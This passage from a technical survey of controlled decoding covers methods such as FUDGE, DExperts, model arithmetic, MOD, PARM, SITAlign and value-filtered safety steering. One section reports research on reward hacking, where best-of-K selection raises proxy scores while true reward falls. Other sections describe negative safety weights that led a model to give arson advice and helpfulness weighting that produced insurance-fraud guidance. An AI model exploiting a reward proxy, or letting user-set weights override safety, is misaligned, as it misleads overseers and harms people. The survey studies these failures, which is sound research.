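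The right control strength can also vary from token to token. Shin and colleagues found that DialoGPT's next-token distribution had higher entropy at adjectives than at prepositions, where grammar leaves less choice. When they adjusted the strength at each token, FUDGE's emotion accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.0% with emotion controlled alone, but only from 66.2% to 66.4% with emotion and dialogue act controlled together. Badly timed control therefore explains little of the accuracy lost by adding the second attribute. Llama 2 gained more from the same change, recovering all of its loss on emotion but less than a third of its loss on dialogue acts.

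### COLD with one constraint removed

Qin and colleagues showed that constraints can compete within a single energy function. They removed one term at a time from COLD's energy function for story bridging, and people rated the results for 125 examples on a five-point scale.

| Energy function | Grammar | Fit with beginning | Fit with ending | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 4.17 | 3.96 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
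| Without n-gram match | 4.54 | 3.82 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Without right-to-left fluency | 4.35 | 3.97 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Without future tokens | 4.61 | 4.07 | 2.75 | 2.77 |

Every removal improved grammar and reduced coherence. Even removing the right-to-left model, which was supposed to make the text more fluent, improved grammar. Qin and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced competition among the constraints. The trade-off was clearest for the future-token term, which helped the new sentence lead into the ending but worsened its grammar and its fit with the beginning.

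The differences in coherence, from 0.03 to 0.14, are no larger than the full system's variation between rounds of rating. The effect on grammar is larger and went in the same direction all three times.

### Impossible demands and failed searches

Kumar and colleagues expected that MuCoLa would have difficulty continuing a prompt with positive sentiment while including a word usually associated with negative sentiment, or the reverse. They tested this with one keyword and their best setup for controlling sentiment, which used two sentiment classifiers. MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two constraints are incompatible in most cases.

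The failure rate alone doesn't support that conclusion. "The awful weather couldn't spoil a wonderful evening" is a positive sentence that contains "awful". Kumar and colleagues don't report checking whether suitable texts existed for the prompts on which MuCoLa failed, and there are several other ways to fail:

- Suitable texts exist, but the base model rarely writes them.
- Suitable texts exist and are reasonably common, but MuCoLa's inexact sampler doesn't reach them.
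- The sampler finds a suitable text, but a classifier rejects it because it gives too much weight to the word "awful".

One text that satisfies every constraint proves that the constraints can be met together, and a person can often write such a text. Proving that they can't be met together is much harder, because a better search might succeed where earlier ones failed. If people could write suitable sentences for most of Kumar and colleagues' prompts, and the classifiers accepted them, the failures would be due to the sampler or the base model.

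When a method with explicit limits fails, the user can see which limit the text missed. A weighted sum always ranks some text highest, even if that text completely ignores one of the demands. The request for a text that was both positive and negative showed that FUDGE's rescaling has the same drawback.

### Losses nobody asked for

Users also care about qualities they don't list, such as accuracy and relevance. If the score leaves these out, only staying close to the base model helps preserve them. Among texts with the same score, steering keeps the base model's relative probabilities, so an accurate text that was 20 times as likely as an inaccurate one remains 20 times as likely.

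That protection weakens when the inaccurate text scores higher. Suppose it is slightly more cheerful and scores 1 higher. Steering multiplies its odds by e^λ, so at λ = 1 the accurate text is still 7.4 times as likely. At λ = 3 the two are about equally likely, and at λ = 5 the inaccurate one is 7.4 times as likely. If the inaccurate text scores 1 higher on each of three attributes, the effects add up, and a strength of 1 for each also makes the two texts about equally likely.

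*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) warns against treating stronger guidance as a way to make AI agents more reliable. In its model, strengthening the guidance enlarges whatever effect it already has, helpful or harmful. Guidance reduces false statements when it rewards checking evidence, but increases them when it rewards detail or confidence regardless of the evidence.

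Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive how quickly a steered model moves away from its base. For a small change to the logits, the KL divergence at one token is about half the variance of the change, with each token weighted by its base probability. Doubling a small control strength therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. In the DExperts example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the divergence from 0.009 to 0.032.

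The rule holds only for small changes. The divergence is 0.34 at α = 1 and 0.50 at α = 2. It can't exceed 0.60 in this example, the value when "thanked" has all the probability. But the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so modest divergences can add up to a large one. If each of 20 tokens contributed 0.34, the total would be 6.8, more than the 4.6 needed to restrict the base model to the rarest 1% of its texts.

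### When a higher score means a worse text

Steering can also damage the quality that the score is meant to measure. A reward model or classifier only approximates what people want, and strong steering favours texts that score higher than they should. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking in best-of-K selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of K responses. A controlled experiment used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy score that matched the true reward except among the responses it scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As K grew, the average proxy score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell.

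Even rare errors can matter. If they affect only the top 5% of responses, the best of 10 has a 40% chance of being among them, and the best of 50 has a 92% chance. With errors in that range, Khalaf and colleagues found that choosing less aggressively among the same responses increased the true reward by about 10% once K reached roughly 50.

They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward, and used them to choose among responses to 800 prompts. Some of these models produced the same rise and fall. Others matched the larger model so poorly that the best choice was not to steer at all. These experiments selected whole responses rather than reweighting tokens, but they are relevant to controlled decoding because one of the selection methods closely approximates p_base × exp(λ × reward), the distribution many decoders target.

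The true reward doesn't always decline. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-K and similar methods, it has at most one turning point, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The damage depends on which texts the proxy's errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks every text correctly.

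Token-level steering can fail abruptly too. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) steers models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It pushes their predictions away from those of a weaker reference, much as contrastive methods do. A small push improves the output, but the useful range is narrow. With Ouro-1.4B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 8 points at a strength of 0.8 and by 20 points at 1.0. On programming problems, it fell by 10 and 22 points at the same strengths. These drops may reflect general damage to the text rather than reward hacking, since the method has no separate reward model to exploit.

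Errors are especially likely for tokens that rarely occur in training. Berdoz and colleagues report that their rule typically produces degenerate text without the filter that removes implausible tokens. They suspect that limited tuning data make the log ratio unreliable for improbable tokens.

Limiting the reward helps keep the decoder close to the base model. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward always lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence from the base model is at most proportional to B/β. But when a decoder adds several rewards, the bound depends on the range of their sum. Three such rewards can total 3B, which makes the bound three times as loose unless the user lowers their weights.

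## Combining several objectives while decoding

Several newer methods address parts of this problem. Some give the weighted sum a clearer meaning or let users change the weights without retraining a model. Others replace some of the weights with minimum requirements.

### Model arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, treat steering as a compromise between several next-token distributions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. They look for the distribution P that minimises

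λ₁ × KL(P ‖ Q₁) + λ₂ × KL(P ‖ Q₂) + …

A positive weight λ pulls P towards a distribution, and a negative one pushes it away. As long as the weights add up to more than zero, the answer is

P(token) = softmax((λ₁ log Q₁ + λ₂ log Q₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …))

Many earlier methods are special cases of this formula. DExperts gives the base model a weight of 1, the expert α and the anti-expert −α. These weights add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing. For FUDGE, the formula adds the log of the predicted probability, which leaves the sum of the weights unchanged.

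The formula also covers guidance by prompts alone. PREADD runs one model twice, once normally and once with an added sentence introducing a toxic conversation. It gives the normal run a weight of 1 and the toxic run a weight of −0.6, which add up to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 times the normal log-probabilities minus 1.5 times the toxic ones. This is the DExperts formula with only an anti-expert and α = 1.5.

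As the toxic run's weight approaches −1, the sum of the weights approaches zero and the steering becomes very strong. A weight of −0.96 is equivalent to α = 24, which also magnifies small differences between harmless tokens. To prevent this, Dekoninck and colleagues introduce a union operator, which takes the larger of two models' probabilities for each token. They subtract the union of the toxic and normal runs instead of the toxic run. If the normal run gives a token the higher probability, the subtraction and the division cancel and the token keeps its original weight, so only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely lose weight.

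Suppose that, in the letter example, the toxic prompt changes the probabilities of "thanked", "insulted" and "ignored" to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10.

| Token | Normal run | Toxic run | Toxic run subtracted, 0.6 | Union subtracted, 0.6 | Toxic run subtracted, 0.96 | Union subtracted, 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0.547 | 0.30 | 0.817 | 0.679 | over 0.999 | 0.818 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 0.60 | 0.083 | 0.169 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
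| ignored | 0.122 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.152 | under 0.001 | 0.182 |

At 0.96, subtracting the union has the same effect as banning "insulted". Subtracting the toxic run also eliminates "ignored", although the toxic prompt made that word less likely.

Adding a union lets either of two models promote a token by giving it a high probability, whereas multiplying their probabilities suppresses any token that either model rates as unlikely. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama 2 what a UFO is, averaging a "human" and an "alien" version of the model gave a mostly human answer. With the union, the speaker greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned beings from a numbered Earth.

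For their toxicity test, they had models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum and averaged the replies' Perspective scores. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

| Setup | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.288 | 13.46 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.71 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 12.73 |
| Union subtracted, 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.08 |
| Union subtracted, 0.96, plus a classifier | 0.172 | 11.40 |

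The union alone produced text only slightly less toxic than PREADD's, and most of the improvement over PREADD came from combining the union with a classifier. The classifier's weight was 0.04, but the weights also added up to 0.04, so dividing by their sum gave the classifier the same strength as in FUDGE. GPT-4 preferred the combined method's replies to PREADD's in 43% of comparisons and PREADD's in 35%. The test did not include DExperts.

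Dekoninck and colleagues also combined several attributes in a chat model, using a different system prompt for each. One formula mixed happy, simple and sports-themed versions of the model with a helpful one. Over 1,000 tasks, most attributes became steadily stronger as their own weights rose. Perplexity never exceeded 6.2, compared with a high of 4.8 for the single prompts. The results track each attribute only against its own weight, so they don't show how much strengthening one attribute weakens the others.

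Correlated attributes are still a problem, although dividing by the total weight makes it milder in some cases. If someone averages a happy, a cheerful and a formal model with equal weights, and the first two are identical, happiness gets two thirds of the total weight instead of half. Two identical DExperts pairs still double the control strength, because the weights within each pair cancel, so adding the second pair doesn't change the total.

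Every extra prompt requires another run of the model for each token. To save time, the decoder drafts a few tokens with part of the formula, then checks them all at once using the rest of the formula. It accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, full-formula probability / draft probability) and otherwise draws a replacement, chosen so that the output follows the full formula's distribution exactly. For a formula with four model runs per token, this reduced the average to 1.32 runs and the time per token from 97 to 43 milliseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for one ordinary run. The speedup shrinks as steering gets stronger, because the decoder rejects more drafted tokens.

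### Multiplying models tuned for different rewards

The weights in model arithmetic control how close the output stays to each model, not how much reward it earns. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) connect the two. Suppose developers tune several copies of one reference model, each for a different reward r and all with the same KL penalty β. If tuning succeeds completely, each copy has the distribution

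p_i(text) ∝ p_ref(text) × exp(r_i(text)/β)

Raising each copy's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … ∝ p_ref^(w₁ + w₂ + …) × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β)

If the weights add up to one, the right-hand side is the best possible distribution for the weighted reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with the same reference model and penalty. A user can therefore change the weights at any time without further training. If two weights were both 1, the reference model's probabilities would count twice.

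The equal penalties matter too. If developers tuned one copy with β = 0.1 and another with β = 0.2, then with equal weights the first reward would in effect count twice as much as the second.

Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), applies this product to one token at a time and picks the token with the highest result. Working token by token makes the method approximate, because the product of two models' next-token probabilities doesn't show whether the models will agree on later tokens.

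In the letter example, suppose one model is tuned for humour and another for kindness, and both give the three words their base probabilities. After "thanked" or "insulted", the humour model writes a joke 99% of the time and a kind ending 1%, while the kindness model does the reverse. After "ignored", both write the same ending.

| Token | Token-by-token product | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|
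| thanked | 0.547 | 0.367 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 0.222 |
| ignored | 0.122 | 0.411 |

With equal weights, the whole-text product favours "ignored" because it leads to an ending to which both models assign high probability. The token-by-token product doesn't take that ending into account, so MOD picks "thanked" and then has to choose between a joke and a kind ending.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also bound the error from imperfect tuning. If each model's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, and all the models are within a KL divergence C of the reference, the combined distribution diverges from the optimum by at most 2 × e^C × L, which is 0.54 when C = 1 and L = 0.1. The bound applies to the whole-text product, so it doesn't cover the error from choosing tokens separately.

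One experiment compared MOD with rewarded soups, using copies of Llama 2 7B tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Rewarded soups average the copies' weights into one model, so running it takes no more compute than running a single copy. With equal weights on the three rewards, MOD scored 0.44 and the averaged model 0.39, a gain of 12.8%. That percentage depends on where the reward scales place zero. If every reward were one point higher, the same 0.05 difference would be a gain of 3.6%. MOD scored higher at seven of the ten mixed weightings tested, and the averaged model scored higher at the other three, all with at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness.

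Shi and colleagues also combined three finished models, a 7B one specialised in code and two 13B ones tuned for safety and general quality. The derivation doesn't strictly apply here because the three don't share a reference model.

| Weights (code, safety, quality) | Coding | School mathematics | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
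| Quality model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 0.58 |

The combination was worse at coding than any of its component models when they were weighted equally, but better than all of them when the code model had 75% of the weight. A user can't predict this from the weights alone, so they have to test several settings.

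### One reward model for every weighting

MOD needs a tuned copy of the large model for each objective and runs all the copies. GenARM can instead leave the large model unchanged and steer it with one small reward model per objective, adding their weighted log-probabilities to the large model's. But each reward model learns its objective without information about the others, so their signals may conflict when a user combines them.

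Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace the separate reward models with one that takes the user's weights as input. They add a small adjustment to the model's weight matrices:

adjusted matrix = original matrix + s × B × W × A

Here s is a fixed scale, and A and B are thin matrices that stay the same for every user. W is a tiny matrix between them. Part of W is also fixed and captures what the objectives have in common. A linear layer computes the other part, a 4 × 4 block, from the user's weights.

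At each training step, the program draws random weights and computes W. For each objective, it measures the model's error in predicting which of two replies people preferred, then adds up these errors using the same weights. The model is therefore trained on different trade-offs between the objectives before anyone uses it.

Lin and colleagues used 1.1B reward models to steer Llama 2 7B Chat toward helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and tested 36 weightings of the three objectives. They measured the average weighted reward and the hypervolume, which is larger when a method's results cover more and better combinations of the three scores.

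| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Time for 512 tokens | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD with small models | 42.92 | 0.92 | 59.0 s | 4.59 million |
| GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 | 48.4 s | 4.59 million |
| PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 | 39.0 s | 1.53 million |

PARM trained a third as many parameters as GenARM but reduced generation time by only about 19%, because the large model still has to run for every token. In another test, where a 7B PARM model steered a 65B model, PARM's average weighted reward was 3.46, compared with 1.81 for GenARM.

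Adding an objective to PARM requires retraining its single reward model, whereas GenARM needs only one more reward model and can keep the rest. PARM also still optimises a weighted sum, so if two objectives are nearly the same, their weights add up, as they do in MOD.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows the limits of averaging. A user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. The model explains how when all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses when all of it is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it offers steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, starting with making only accurate claims. Here, it is probably better to require harmlessness than to trade it against helpfulness.

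### Thresholds instead of weights

In the earlier example of three drafts, requiring at least 3 on both attributes rules out (10, 0) and (0, 10) and leaves (4, 4), which no weighted sum would select. Ranking the drafts by the lower of their two scores also selects (4, 4), but this method works only if the two scales are comparable.

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one reward while keeping others above a threshold. The paper calls this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon for settling for "good enough" on some goals. At each token, SITAlign looks for the distribution with the highest expected main reward, minus a KL penalty, among those whose expected secondary rewards meet their thresholds. With one secondary reward, the solution is

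p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected final rewards after that token. This is a weighted sum again, but as in MuCoLa, the threshold determines the weight λ, which is zero unless the constraint needs it.

Suppose the main reward in the letter example is for drama, and is 0.1 for "thanked", 0.9 for "insulted" and 0.5 for "ignored". The secondary reward is the chance of a positive text, which FUDGE predicts to be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 for the same three words, and β is 0.5.

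| Threshold for the average chance of a positive text | λ | thanked | insulted | ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.110 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.355 | 0.516 | 0.129 |
| 0.95 | none works | – | – | – |

Without the threshold, the average chance of a positive text is 0.40, so a threshold of 0.35 changes nothing. A threshold of 0.95 can't be met because no word exceeds 0.9. An exact solver would detect this, but SITAlign estimates λ with a quick approximation that doesn't check for it, so a user may get a text that misses the threshold with no warning.

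The threshold applies to the average over texts, so individual texts can fall below it. At a threshold of 0.50, the decoder still picks "insulted" more than half the time. For the three drafts, requiring an average of 3 on the second attribute allows the decoder to choose (10, 0) 70% of the time and (0, 10) the rest. If the KL penalty is small, this mix beats always choosing (4, 4), with an average main reward of 7 instead of 4, even though every text it produces fails one of the two requirements.

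SITAlign is also slow because, like Transfer-Q, it writes continuations of each candidate token. SITAlign does this for ten per step, separately for every reward. The paper bounds the loss from its approximations, but the bound covers the main reward and the constraints together, so it doesn't guarantee that the text meets any particular threshold.

GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of the unsteered model. On a safety dataset, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, while meeting a 50% target for harmlessness. MOD scored higher on harmlessness. The experimenters could also have made MOD more helpful by shifting its weights, so comparing the methods at equal harmlessness would show more clearly which is better.

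### Filtering out only risky tokens

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply a threshold to every token instead of to an average. A small classifier uses the model's internal activations to predict the chance that the finished reply will be safe. The decoder removes every token for which this chance is below the threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that exclude these tokens.

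If we treat FUDGE's predictions in the letter example as chances of safety, setting c = 0.5 only bans "insulted". FUDGE would also shift probability from "ignored" to "thanked", although both are fairly safe.

The filter doesn't reproduce exact conditioning. In the earlier example, where token A leads to success 10% of the time and token B 90% of the time, exact conditioning picks A 10% of the time. The filter picks A half the time if c is 0.05 and never if c is 0.5.

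With perfect predictions, the filter would block every unsafe reply as long as some token always passed, because an unsafe reply has a value of zero once it is complete. The threshold would then determine only how early the filter acts. A high threshold acts early but also interrupts replies that would have turned out safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe replies it interrupts is at most

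c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p over safe replies

where p is the base model's chance of a safe reply to the prompt. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 2.8% at c = 0.2, 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. The proof uses the fact that, among replies that end up safe, the predicted odds of an unsafe ending stay constant on average. They can therefore rise far above their starting value in only a few of these replies.

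The bound requires exact predictions, so in practice Einbinder and colleagues set c using a separate collection of safe replies. The user chooses a limit α on the share of safe replies that the filter may interrupt, and the measured share stayed close to α. This guarantee covers only unnecessary steering, so the output can still be unsafe. If every candidate the decoder draws fails the test, the decoder takes the one with the highest predicted chance of safety, however low that is.

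They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. At similar levels of safety, the filtered replies were about as helpful as those from three other methods and stayed closer to the base model's replies. The table gives the share of harmless replies in one of their comparisons.

| Dataset | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | Filter | Limit on interrupted safe replies (α) |
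|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

These gains required settings at which the filter could interrupt 45% to 85% of safe replies. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study, which can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings for a robustness test, matching the two methods on an estimated safety constraint, so the table doesn't show which method is better at its best setting. They also used the same Llama model to label the training data and to judge the results.

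### Several thresholds, and who sets them

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter only for safety, but suggest extending it to several objectives by giving each its own threshold and dividing the permitted interruptions among them. A user who accepts 10% in total might allow 5% for safety and 5% for politeness.

However, separate thresholds don't solve the problem of correlated attributes. If a user asks for a text that is both positive and negative, which is impossible, "ignored" still passes a threshold of 0.3 on each attribute, with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. It would be better to train one predictor on whether finished texts meet all the demands together. For an impossible request, it would predict a chance near zero after every token, so the program could stop and tell the user. This requires enough examples of texts that meet all the demands, and a new predictor for each combination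 of demands.

People still have to choose the weights and thresholds for these methods. Users of MOD and PARM set the weights, usually by trial and error. With SITAlign, someone must also decide which reward comes first and what counts as good enough on the others. For harmlessness, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* uses a threshold of −12 on a scale from −36 to 0, because GPT-4 judged over 90% of replies above it to be harmless. A different reward model would need a different threshold, and whether 90% is enough is also a judgment people have to make.

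In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) go further and let users supply the scoring functions. Their method treats decoding as a search guided by these functions, which can score required keywords and length as well as harmlessness and helpfulness. They argue that training builds in the developer's view of which principles should apply to everyone.

Letting users set the weights is risky when one of the objectives is safety. MOD accepts negative weights as long as the weights sum to one. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 2 and a harmless model a weight of −1, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −12.0, and the combined model gave advice on setting a house on fire. To make a safety limit hold, developers have to enforce it outside the settings that users control.
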